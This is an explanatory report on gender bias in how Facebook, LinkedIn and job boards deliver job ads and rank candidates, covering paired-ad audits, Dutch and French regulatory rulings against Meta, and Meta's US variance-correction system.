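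The software engineering jobs were at the chipmaker Nvidia and the streaming company Netflix. Women made up 19 percent of Nvidia's employees and perhaps only 14 percent of its technical staff, compared with 35 percent of the technical staff at Netflix. The sales jobs were at Leith Automotive, a car dealership, and Reeds Jewelers. Nationally, women hold 17.9 percent of sales jobs at car dealerships and 62 percent of those in jewellery shops.

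The ads avoided gendered wording, showed a company logo or a photo of its offices, and linked to real vacancies. In February 2021, Imana and colleagues ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn. They budgeted $50 per ad and chose the objective of finding people likely to act on it. They repeated every test with three different audiences, each with roughly equal numbers of men and women from North Carolina's voter records.

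LinkedIn does not tell advertisers how many men and women saw an ad, so the researchers again relied on location. They divided the state's counties into two halves and uploaded only male voters from one half and only female voters from the other. They then counted anyone who saw the ad in a "male" county as a man. In some audiences, they swapped which half supplied the men and which supplied the women.

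### Testing the difference between two ads

To decide whether a pair of ads had reached different audiences, Imana and colleagues compared the share of each ad's showings that went to women. Their test statistic was

*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the women's shares for the two ads, *s* is the share for both ads combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of showings. If the platform treats the ads alike, *Z* will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5 percent of the time.

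In one LinkedIn test, women received 232 of the 426 Instacart showings with a known location (54.5 percent) and 233 of the 474 Domino's showings (49.2 percent). The difference of about five points was in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance (*Z* of about 1.59, using the combined share of 51.7 percent).

The "conversion" objective is to find people likely to act on an ad, and the "reach" objective is to show it to as many people as possible.

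| Job | Employers | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's and Instacart | Skew in 3 of 3 tests | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia and Netflix | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith and Reeds | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, when the objective was conversion, the employer with more women on its staff always had the larger share of women in its ad audience. For the sales jobs, *Z* was 11 or more. The formula assumes that each showing is independent, which is doubtful if Facebook showed an ad to the same person several times. But because *Z* grows with the square root of the number of showings, a *Z* of 11 would still be 5.5, far above the threshold, if only a quarter of the showings counted as independent.

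The reach tests asked Facebook only for the largest possible audience. When an employer instead asks for people likely to apply, it is in effect asking Facebook to predict who they are, and Facebook could defend a skewed result by saying that it was following instructions. The gaps were smaller in the reach tests, which suggests that predicting applications adds to the skew, but seven of the nine tests still found a significant difference. Facebook's own choices must therefore have caused at least part of the skew.

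### What equal qualifications leave open

The paired ads are good evidence that differences in qualifications don't explain the skew, but the evidence is stronger for some jobs than others. Selling cars may require different knowledge from selling jewellery, and an engineer suited to Nvidia may not suit Netflix. The qualifications for delivering pizza and groceries are much less likely to differ, and Facebook also showed the ads for those jobs to skewed audiences.

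Equal qualifications do not imply equal interest, however. Perhaps women were more likely than men to respond to the Instacart ad, and Facebook predicted this correctly. People who think a platform should show users what they are likely to want would not object to that. Imana and colleagues argue that such a prediction may still amount to unlawful discrimination, because it affects who hears about a job for reasons unrelated to their ability to do it. Their case is strongest for people whose interests differ from those of their group. A woman who would have liked to deliver pizzas, for example, loses the chance to apply because other women were less interested.

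She would also struggle to find out which job ads she had missed. Anyone can pick up a newspaper aimed at the other sex and read its job pages, as Ali and colleagues point out, but Facebook users cannot easily see the ads shown to other people.

### Why LinkedIn might differ

In the one LinkedIn test for which Imana and colleagues printed the counts, women received 52.7 percent of the showings of the Nvidia ad and 53.1 percent of those of the Netflix ad. Only one of the nine LinkedIn tests, for sales jobs, gave a significant result, and it barely passed the threshold. The researchers say the difference ran opposite to what they expected, though their text is inconsistent about which employer's ad reached more women. If there were no real differences, nine independent tests at the 5 percent level would still produce at least one false positive about 37 percent of the time, so a single marginal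 result is weak evidence of skewed delivery.

The experiment cannot show why the two platforms differed. LinkedIn holds detailed information about its members' careers and might rely on it more than Facebook can. LinkedIn had also worked on fairness in some of its other recommendation systems, but the researchers knew of no public claim that it had done so for ads.

The audit was also better able to detect skew on Facebook than on LinkedIn. With about 450 usable showings per ad, as in the Domino's and Instacart example, the share of women in the two audiences had to differ by roughly 6.5 percentage points to produce a significant result. LinkedIn hides the location of viewers in counties where an ad reached two or fewer people, which made 31 to 44 percent of showings unusable in the tests with published counts.

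Inferring gender from location also introduces errors. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann showed that errors in inferring viewers' demographics can hide a real skew. If an audit misclassifies the gender of 10 percent of men and 10 percent of women, a real difference of 10 points between two ads will appear as 8 points. Facebook reported gender directly, so its results did not have this problem. The LinkedIn tests make a skew as strong as Facebook's unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller one.

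### When a skew in both directions still hurts women

Press coverage of the 2021 audit concentrated on women. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) reported that Facebook was withholding certain job ads from women because of their gender. That fairly described the Domino's, Nvidia and car sales results. But the audit also found that men made up a smaller share of the audience for the Instacart, Netflix and jewellery ads than for the ads paired with them. In 2019, men made up only 15 percent of the audience for the supermarket cashier ads. Facebook tended to show people ads for work that their own sex already did, rather than favouring men for jobs in general.

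This can still leave women worse off if the jobs men see pay more. Suppose Facebook shows 100 ads for warehouse work at $22 an hour and 100 for childcare at $15. Men see 90 of the warehouse ads and 10 of the childcare ads, and women see the rest. Each sex sees 100 ads, but the average pay in those ads is $21.30 for men and $15.70 for women. An audit that counted only how many job ads each sex saw would find no difference.

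Neither Facebook audit measured pay, so the size of any pay effect is unknown. Google showed ads for coaching for jobs above $200,000 mostly to male users, which clearly disadvantaged women. There was no obvious disadvantage to a woman in seeing the Netflix vacancy instead of the one at Nvidia. Pay differences within one occupation may be small. *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Kuhn, 2025) found that on China's largest job boards, the jobs recommended to women paid 0.2 percent less than those recommended to men with identical profiles. But that study compared people looking for work in the same occupation and industry. The skew between ads for lumber workers and cashiers is across occupations, where pay can differ much more.

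Human recruiters tend to call men back less often than women for female-dominated jobs, so if men are also less likely to see ads for those jobs, they are disadvantaged at both stages.

### Audits since 2021

Later tests suggest that the pattern continued for some time. The campaign group Global Witness advertised vacancies for mechanics and pre-school staff in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa, and published its results in 2023. According to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, 91 percent of the people who saw the mechanic ads were men, and 79 percent of those who saw the pre-school ads were women. These jobs require different training, so differences in qualifications might explain the results, an explanation that the paired ads had largely ruled out.

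After a legal settlement over housing ads, Meta changed how it delivers job ads in the United States, which limits how far the 2019 and 2021 results apply to its current system. A 2025 audit by Imana, Shen and colleagues compared ads that went through the new correction system with identical ads that did not. The uncorrected ads indicate how strongly Meta's ordinary delivery still split audiences by gender.

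To measure gender skew, the researchers ran six ads with three audiences each. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. In 15 of the 18 uncorrected runs, the gender mix was within 5 percentage points of the expected mix. But the racial mix deviated by more than 10 points in all 18 runs that measured it.

The small gender differences are surprising because the researchers chose the hair and golf ads partly for their stereotypical appeal to women and men, respectively. Meta's delivery may have become less sensitive to gender since 2019, but the audit cannot establish this. None of the six ads was for a job. The expected mix was also an estimate, averaged from the audiences of the corrected ads. When the researchers declared an ad as a job ad to test the correction for employment, they measured only its effect on delivery by race.

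Ad delivery on Meta's platforms was still gendered in 2024, at least for political ads. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) examined more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from that year's European elections, none of which explicitly targeted one gender. Populist parties' ads were significantly more likely to reach men than other parties' ads were, even after controlling for the ads' content, other targeting choices and competition on the platform. Because the study used regression on existing ads rather than matched pairs, other differences between the parties' campaigns could explain part of the gap.

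## Regulators' rulings on Meta's job ads and the company's correction system

Since 2018, campaigners in the United States and Europe have asked regulators to act on Facebook's job ads. They first complained about employers that had excluded women from their ads' audiences. After Facebook removed that option, they turned to how Facebook itself delivers ads. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France both concluded that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminates by gender, but neither decision forces Meta to change it. In the United States, a settlement over housing ads led Meta to build a system that corrects skewed delivery. Meta also uses it for job ads, but an independent test suggests that it has much less effect on them than on housing ads.

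### From excluding women to steering ads

In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a law firm and a trade union filed charges with the EEOC against Facebook and ten employers. A charge is a formal complaint that workers must file before they can sue under Title VII. According to the charges, the employers had used Facebook's targeting options to show job ads only to men. The employers included the police department of Greensboro, North Carolina, and businesses that sold tyres, replaced windows or moved furniture. Most of the ads were for work in male-dominated fields.

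US law forbids employers to target job ads by sex, so the case against them was simple. Facebook was harder to challenge because online platforms are generally not liable for what other people publish on them. The ACLU argued that Facebook had done more than publish the ads, because it had let employers choose which gender to target, provided the user data that made this possible, and delivered the ads accordingly.

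In a March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from using gender, age or race to exclude people from job, housing or credit ads. Later that year, the EEOC declared that limiting a job ad's audience by gender or age was unlawful. But the settlement changed only ad targeting. Advocates and academics warned at the time that Facebook's delivery software could produce similar audiences without any instruction from the employer, according to Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination against women* (2022). Facebook agreed to study the problem but did not commit to fixing it.

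In December 2022, Real Women in Trucking, a non-profit that represents women truck drivers, filed an EEOC charge alleging that Facebook's software skewed the delivery of job ads by gender. The group's lawyers, Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi (2022), listed more than 75 job ads that employers had run on Facebook in *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. An ad for truck drivers around Durham and Raleigh, North Carolina, was open to all adults, but 94 percent of the people who saw it were men and 5 percent were women. An ad for a fleet mechanic in Chicago reached an audience that was more than 99 percent male. By comparison, women made up 54 percent of the Facebook users whom the platform classed as interested in job hunting.

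Other ads reached few men, who made up 17 percent of the audience for hospitality and food-service jobs at a health care facility, 6 percent for a home care aide job and 2 percent for an administrative assistant job. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi argue that the ads that reached few men tended to be for lower-paid work. They compare the algorithm to recruiters in the 1960s who labelled jobs "male" or "female", and argue that steering an ad away from women is as unlawful as excluding them.

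The charge drew on real employers' ads, whereas the researchers in the academic audits bought their own. Some of the gender splits were wider than those in the audits, but the sample is not representative. Facebook's public ad library gives a gender breakdown only for ads that the company classes as being about social issues, elections or politics, so the lawyers could use only job ads placed in that category, sometimes by mistake. They also naturally chose examples that helped their case.

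The comparison with job hunters in general is also weak. Many women who want a job do not want to drive a truck or lack the licence, and Facebook could argue that it was looking for people who wanted the work and were licensed to do it. According to the charge, the employers' own targeting choices did not explain the gap. For instance, women were 51 percent of the users Facebook listed as interested in construction. But people can be interested in construction without being qualified for it, so the paired ads for drivers at Domino's and Instacart are better evidence on this point.

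Meta told Claims Journal that it was reviewing the complaint and "actively building technology designed to make additional progress in this area." The EEOC can respond to a charge by suing or giving the complainant permission to sue. The web page for Ebadolahi's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) describes the trucking charge as a request for an investigation and reports no outcome.

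### Global Witness's test ads

The campaign group Global Witness brought the issue to European regulators. In 2021, it placed ads for real vacancies in the United Kingdom and let Facebook's delivery system choose who saw them. Men made up 96 percent of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75 percent of those who saw the ad for pilots. Women made up 95 percent of those who saw the ad for nursery nurses and 77 percent of those who saw the ad for psychologists.

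Global Witness also submitted job ads that excluded women or people over 55. Facebook asked the group to confirm that the ads complied with the non-discrimination policy, then approved them. Global Witness withdrew the ads before anyone saw them. At that time, the targeting restrictions from the 2019 settlement applied only in the United States and Canada, so British job seekers were exposed both to employers who excluded women and to skewed delivery.

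Global Witness asked Britain's equality and data protection regulators to investigate. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in", and that it was considering restricting targeting in more countries. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Facebook later extended the restrictions to more than 40 European countries and territories. This solved the problem of discriminatory targeting by advertisers, but not that of bias in how Facebook's own system delivers ads.

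Global Witness then ran its mechanic and pre-school ads in six countries, with the strongly gendered results already described. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, said in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Because Facebook's software can choose who sees an ad based on its picture alone, the neutral pictures make it more likely that the system was responding to the job itself.

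Bureau Clara Wichmann and Fondation des Femmes used these results in complaints to the equality bodies and data protection authorities of the Netherlands and France, their respective countries.

### The Dutch decision

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads was prohibited indirect discrimination. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the Institute considered the gender splits in the delivery of test ads enough to presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifted to Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, and it failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate.

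That helps explain how the complainants could win with evidence that would not settle the question scientifically. Mechanics and pre-school teachers need different training, and an outsider cannot tell whether Facebook selected people by training or by gender, but Meta has the data to find out. Once the presumption applied, the uncertainty counted against Meta.

The Institute also relied on Meta's concessions. The company acknowledged that a user's gender can be part of the data the algorithm uses, and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. According to Bannor, Meta told the hearing that the algorithm also uses age, interests and location. These statements make it more plausible that Facebook uses gender directly, which the academic audits could not establish, but they do not show how much gender affects the result.

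Because the algorithm learns from clicks, it can strengthen a stereotype over time unless someone checks it. The Institute concluded that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm and must now revise it. The complainants had also alleged age discrimination, but the Institute did not find any.

Meta's main defence, according to Anadolu Agency, was that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The company declined to comment to CNN on the ruling. In 2023, it had told CNN that it did not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender and that it was working with outside experts on "algorithmic fairness". The ban on targeting by gender does not address the complaint, which was about ad delivery.

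The decision is not legally binding, although a court would have to consider it if the complainants sued. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in artificial intelligence, told Dotto that the Dutch data protection regulator could also impose a fine or order Meta to modify the algorithm.

### The French decision

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, similarly found that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this was indirect discrimination, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It ruled on 10 October 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers, had brought the case with Global Witness.

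The two parts of that finding are hard to reconcile. The first sounds like direct discrimination, but Facebook's rule of showing each ad to the people most likely to respond applies to everyone, so it looks more like indirect discrimination. The distinction matters because a company can try to justify indirect discrimination. Meta could argue that showing people ads that interest them is a legitimate aim, but it would then have to explain why it could not pursue that aim with less skewed delivery of job ads.

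Floriane Volt of Fondation des Femmes said the practice limits women's access to male-dominated sectors, which tend to pay more. But the tests did not measure pay, and they also showed men missing out on the pre-school vacancies.

The Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France correct the system within three months, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. A recommendation does not have the force of a court order. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options.

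The three months ended in early 2026. When Anadolu Agency covered the two cases again that October, it described both decisions but mentioned no appeal, court case or change to the algorithm. Campaigners can now cite an official finding, but there is no sign yet that the decisions have changed which job ads Europeans see.

### How Meta corrects delivery in the United States

In June 2022, Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US Department of Justice accused it of discriminatory housing advertising. The settlement required Meta to bring the gender and racial mix of each housing ad's audience closer to that of the people who could have seen the ad. Meta built the Variance Reduction System to do this and voluntarily extended it to ads for jobs and credit. It did not make the same change in Europe, an omission that a Global Witness campaigner called "outrageous".

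The system first calculates a baseline, called the eligible ratio. It counts all the ads that people who fit the advertiser's targeting saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and works out what share went to each gender. If an audience contains equal numbers of men and women, but the men saw 40,000 ads in total and the women 60,000, the eligible ratio is 40 percent men and 60 percent women. The baseline therefore depends on the number of people in each group, how much they use the platform, and how many ads Meta already shows them.

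Once the ad is running, the system calculates the delivery ratio, which is each gender's share of the ad's showings. It then compares the two:

variance = ½ × (|*E*ₘ − *D*ₘ| + |*E*_w − *D*_w|)

Here *E* is the eligible ratio and *D* is the delivery ratio, for men (m) and women (w). If the eligible ratio is 50 percent for each sex and 60 percent of the showings go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 percent. That is the fraction of showings that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio. The calculation leaves out people of unknown gender.

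To reduce the variance, the system changes the ad's bids in the auction. It repeatedly measures who has seen the ad, adding random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy. When a new person becomes available, it multiplies the bid by a factor that makes the ad more or less likely to win. One part of the software predicts from past data whether a higher or lower bid would help, using the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person. This part does not receive the person's gender or race. Meta does not tell advertisers about these adjustments.

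The settlement sets targets for housing ads, but no legal target applies to job ads. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, the gender variance must be no more than 10 percent in 91.7 percent of ads and no more than 5 percent in 84.5 percent. If men and women account for equal numbers of eligible showings, a 10 percent limit still allows an audience that is 60 percent men.

A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checks Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, although the Justice Department had to approve the choice. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from figures Meta provides, but it does not run test ads and receives no information about what the correction costs advertisers.

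### Meeting the target without helping anyone

In the earlier example of the haulage firm, an ad can meet the target without reaching any more women. The firm bids 50 cents per click, and the platform predicts that men are twice as likely to click as women. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women online, and the same competition for both, the firm wins 800 auctions for men and 400 for women.

Suppose the system doubles the bid for women. The ad is then worth 100 × 0.01 + 0.2 = 1.2 cents in an auction for a woman, the same as for a man, and wins 800 auctions for each sex. If the system instead halves the bid for men, the ad is worth 25 × 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.7 cents in an auction for a man, the same as for a woman, and wins 400 auctions for each sex.

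| | Showings to men | Showings to women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 800 | 400 | 17% |
| Bid for women doubled | 800 | 800 | 0% |
| Bid for men halved | 400 | 400 | 0% |

Both corrections meet the target perfectly, but halving the bid for men does so only by taking the ad away from 400 of them, which lawyers and computer scientists call levelling down. The women who saw the ad might compete with fewer male applicants, but no additional woman sees it. Doubling the bid for women helps them but costs more, because the strongest competing ad in the extra auctions is worth 1 cent instead of 0.5. A firm with a fixed budget would therefore run out of money sooner.

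The target is also based on how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it. Ebadolahi gives the extreme case of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, this ad has zero variance.

### Testing the correction from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the correction system by running ads in pairs. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched on the correction. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads and may reject undeclared ones. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

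The correction worked well for race, bringing the variance below 10 percent in all 18 pairs that measured it and below 5 percent in 15 of them. Estimating Meta's baseline from the corrected ads tends to make the correction look accurate, but the estimate closely matched the composition of the accounts the researchers had targeted, so this probably made little difference. The uncorrected ads had too little gender skew to show how well the system handles an ad as skewed as the one for truck drivers.

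Across all 36 pairs, the corrected ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent. The researchers had expected the hair-product ad to reach mostly Black women. In all three of its tests comparing men and women, the corrected version reached fewer of both. This is levelling down, although the evidence comes from one ad. The two versions of each ad had to run on different samples of people, so competition from other advertisers may have affected individual pairs.

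The system changed delivery less when the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a job ad. Black users made up 55 to 60 percent of its viewers, compared with 60 to 65 percent without any correction and 43 to 44 percent when it was declared as a housing ad. The variance stayed above the 10 percent limit that applies to housing. This shows that results for housing ads cannot be assumed to hold for job ads, but the test covered one ad and measured only race, so it does not show how the system affects the gender mix for job ads. Meta has not published its targets for job ads, so it is hard to tell whether the system is missing them or Meta has set looser targets than for housing.

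Even the binding targets for housing allow large exceptions, because an ad with 1,000 showings counts the same as one with a million. The race target lets 19 percent of ads exceed the 10 percent limit. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms and found that the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of all showings. If spending on housing ads is similarly uneven, Meta could meet the target while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers do not claim that Meta does this but recommend that the reviewer check. The system also ignores age, so it would not address the complaint in the trucking charge that older workers miss job ads.

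Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They split the $20 budget into four separate $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than the corrected campaign did, at a lower cost per person. The higher costs therefore come from how Meta built its system rather than from fairer delivery itself. Employers cannot use this method themselves, because Facebook no longer allows separate job ads for men and women, but Meta could split the budget for them. Equal budgets would still not guarantee equal audiences, as Corpus and Koenecke found on Google.

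## Job boards that recommend vacancies and rank candidates

An experiment on China's four largest job boards found that they used people's declared gender to choose which jobs to recommend. The jobs recommended to women paid almost as much as those recommended to men, but the jobs shown only to women were much more likely to mention appearance. Studies of American and Danish sites found that software ranked women slightly lower than men or recommended them less often to recruiters. Those studies examined real candidates, who can differ in ways other than gender, so they are weaker evidence that gender was the cause.

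### Matching profiles on four Chinese job boards

Zhang and Kuhn created 2,240 fictitious job seekers in pairs. The man and woman in each pair had the same education, experience and current job, and wanted the same kind of work in the same city, so they differed only in name and declared gender. The profiles on each board covered 35 combinations of industry and occupation, including mostly male occupations such as software engineering and mostly female ones such as administrative assistance. All four boards require users to state whether they are male or female, and China allows recommendation software to use the answer.

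The experiment ran from July 2020 to April 2021. The researchers posted both profiles in each pair at the same time and immediately recorded the jobs the board recommended to each. Two weeks later they noted how often recruiters had viewed the profiles, recorded the top ten recommendations, applied to all ten, refreshed the page and recorded the next ten. They did this three times, two weeks apart.

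Every profile applied to whatever the board recommended, so differences between the lists could not arise from men and women choosing different jobs. The price of reaching women might explain such differences on Facebook, but it could not explain them on a job board, where vacancies do not compete with shops' ads.

On average, 12.4% of the jobs recommended to one profile in a pair were not recommended to the other. This difference alone is not evidence of bias, because recommendation software often spreads candidates across vacancies, and two men with identical profiles might also see different jobs. The experiment had no same-sex pairs to show how often this happens. But random variation would not consistently give men better-paid jobs, so Zhang and Kuhn compared the jobs that only the man saw with those that only the woman saw.

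### A small pay gap and a larger gap in wording

| Jobs recommended to women, compared with men's | Jobs that only one profile saw | All recommended jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

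The gaps in the last column are smaller because they cover the whole list, and the two profiles saw the same job 87.6 percent of the time. The 1.54 percent pay gap applies only to the other 12.4 percent of the list, so the gap across the whole list is about 0.2 percent. The whole-list figure is the better measure of the effect on a job seeker, who sees all the recommendations. Jobs shown only to men were also slightly more likely to be at firms with at least 1,000 employees, but did not require more education. Among jobs that only one profile saw, the pay gap was widest in male-dominated fields, at 3.3 percent in the 2024 version of Zhang and Kuhn.

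The researchers compared the ads' wording using the 172 most common words and phrases. Of these, 36 appeared significantly more often in the jobs shown only to women and 22 in those shown only to men. The largest difference was in mentions of the applicant's figure, which were 18 percentage points more likely in women's jobs. Women's jobs were also about 9 points more likely to require a careful applicant and 6 points more likely to offer maternity leave. Men's jobs were about 5 points more likely to mention leadership and 4 points more likely to mention pressure.

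Zhang and Kuhn then scored how stereotypical each word was, using word lists from earlier research, surveys on an American and a Chinese platform, and ChatGPT's classification. A word rated female in all four sources, such as "patient", scored 4. They added up the word scores in each ad to get the totals used in the table. The gap in female wording was widest in entry-level and female-dominated jobs.

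### Gender, recruiters' reactions or past applications

The first recommendations helped to separate the possible causes, because the researchers recorded them before any recruiter had seen the profiles and before any applications had been made. The boards could use only what the profiles contained. The gaps in experience, firm size and wording were already about as large as in the experiment as a whole. The pay gap was about three-quarters as large, but the estimate was too imprecise in this smaller sample to be statistically significant.

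The two profiles differed only in gender and name, so the boards must have used one or the other. Zhang and Kuhn think the boards used the declared gender, since inferring gender from a name would add little when the profile already states it.

Over the next two weeks, recruiters could find the profiles by searching. The share of top-ten recommendations that differed within a pair then rose from 9.7 to 12.2 percent, the largest increase between any two consecutive lists. The share was also higher for pairs that recruiters had viewed more often. The boards therefore probably use recruiters' reactions, although profiles in occupations with many vacancies might attract more views and receive more varied recommendations anyway. The gaps in pay, experience and firm size did not grow. The gap in stereotypically female wording grew, but the increase could have been due to chance.

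Once the profiles began applying for jobs, the share of differing recommendations rose to 17.6 percent. The gap in female wording across all recommended jobs also grew, from about 0.07 to just over 0.10 standard deviations. Either the applications or recruiters' continuing reactions could have caused these increases. To isolate the effect of the applications, the researchers compared lists collected seconds before and after the profiles applied. None of the gaps grew significantly, though this test could easily have missed a small effect.

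Matching on declared gender therefore mattered most. But the software may have learned what to match from other people's behaviour. It could have recommended jobs that earlier users with similar profiles had applied for, or jobs from recruiters who had responded well to those users. The experiment can rule out a large role only for the new profiles' own applications and recruiters' reactions to them. It also does not show that deleting the gender field would remove the bias, because real resumes contain proxies for gender that the fictitious pairs lacked.

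Zhang and Kuhn point out that the profiles did not state any preferences about hours or travel, so the boards were in effect using gender to guess them. This helps women who want flexible hours but hides suitable jobs from women who would rather travel. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that boards ask job seekers what they want.

### How Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder ranked candidates

Recruiters can also search a job board's resumes and contact people who have not applied, though this is often less common than considering applicants. On one of the Chinese boards in 2018, 82.4 percent of the resumes that employers downloaded came from applications.

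In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) examined how Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder ranked candidates in resume searches. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 American cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates, whose gender they inferred. They tested whether men ranked higher than women with similar education, experience, skills and job titles, accounting for how recently each candidate had updated their resume.

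Their statistical model predicts the base-2 logarithm of a candidate's rank, where rank 1 is the top of the list. The estimated effect of being a man ranged from −0.012 to −0.071, depending on the site and the set of candidates. For the largest estimate, the conversion is

man's rank = woman's rank × 2^(−0.071) ≈ 0.95 × woman's rank

If a woman ranked 50th, a similar man would therefore rank between 47th and 48th. With the smallest estimate, the difference would be less than half a place. By comparison, how recently a candidate had updated their resume could change their rank on Indeed about fourfold.

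Men ranked higher than women in all 12 versions of the model, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. These included versions that compared men only with women whose recorded characteristics closely matched theirs. The gap varied by job title.

This is weaker evidence of bias than the Chinese experiment, because real men and women can differ in ways the researchers cannot see. If men replied to recruiters more quickly and a site gave quick repliers a higher rank, men would rank above women with the same education and experience even if the site did not use gender. In separate controlled experiments, Chen and colleagues found no sign that the sites used inferred gender directly. The gap is therefore more likely to come from proxies or unmeasured differences.

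### How one place in the ranking affects visibility

A small difference in rank matters most near the point where a recruiter stops reading. Suppose a recruiter looks only at the first page of 25 candidates, and a man is equally likely to appear at any rank from 21 to 30 across many searches. If an equally qualified woman always ranks one place below him, she appears at ranks 22 to 31. The recruiter would then see him in 50% of searches and her in 40%.

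The recruiter sees the man when he ranks 21st to 25th, which happens five times out of ten, and the woman when she ranks 22nd to 25th, which happens four times out of ten. Her average rank is only about 4 percent worse (26.5 instead of 25.5), but her chance of being seen is 20 percent lower.

The effect of a one-place gap is smaller if the candidates' ranks vary more. If the man could appear anywhere from 1 to 50 and the woman from 2 to 51, their chances of reaching the first page would be 50 and 48 percent. The gap makes no difference to candidates who always appear near the top or who never reach the first page.

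Recruiters employed by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, read further, viewing a median of 84 CVs per vacancy (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*). That was still a tiny fraction of the more than 180,000 CVs in the database.

### The first page on LinkedIn

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) found that women made up a smaller share of the first page of LinkedIn's results than of the results further down. They used a basic version of LinkedIn's recruiting product and inferred gender mostly from first names. For their main gender analysis, they made searches specific enough to return every matching candidate, so that they could compare women's share of the top results with their share of the full list.

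In nearly every search, women were under-represented on the first page of results, which lists 25 candidates. Their cumulative share had caught up by about rank 75, so many of the women missing from the first page must have appeared on the second or third, where fewer recruiters would see them.

LinkedIn had tried to prevent this. In 2019 it described a method that reorders results to keep each gender's share close to its share of the matching candidates at every point in the list. If 40 percent of the matches are women, the first 25 results should include 10 women. LinkedIn reported that, on average, the worse-represented gender's share of the top 100 rose from 77 to 99 percent of its expected level.

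The method rounds to whole people, so it can leave women up to one person short. This shortfall matters in the first few ranks but much less across a page of 25. LinkedIn may also have changed its system since 2019, or classified some candidates' gender differently from the researchers. The basic product hides some candidates, which adds error.

The audit measures who appears near the top of the search results, but does not test whether LinkedIn treats equally suitable men and women differently. LinkedIn ranks candidates partly by how likely they seem to respond to a recruiter, much as Facebook predicts who will respond to an ad. If the men in these searches seemed more suitable or more responsive, they would rank higher even if LinkedIn did not use gender directly.

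### Software and recruiters choosing from the same CVs

Kaya and Bogers could compare the software's choices with recruiters' choices at Jobindex. Kaya works for the company and had access to records of 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. The software recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy. The recruiter could consult this list or ignore it, then search the database by hand.

Women in the CV database received recommendations at 0.64 times the rate of men. The ratio was 0.70 when counting only the software's top choices, up to the number of people the recruiter contacted. Both ratios are below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

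The recruiters' own choices were closer to parity than the software's. In the 37,070 cases where recruiters consulted the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the software's top choices and 0.85 for the people they contacted. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between vacancies cannot explain the gap. The search results hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters could not simply pick women from the list. When recruiters only searched by hand, the ratio was 0.81. Checking the software's list may have raised the ratio, but recruiters decided when to use it, so the vacancies may have differed.

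None of these ratios fully accounts for whether candidates suited the job. Jobindex would recommend more men if it had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, even if every list were fair. The mix of vacancies is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because women's share of the people recruiters contacted exceeded their share of CVs in only 13 of 87 job categories.

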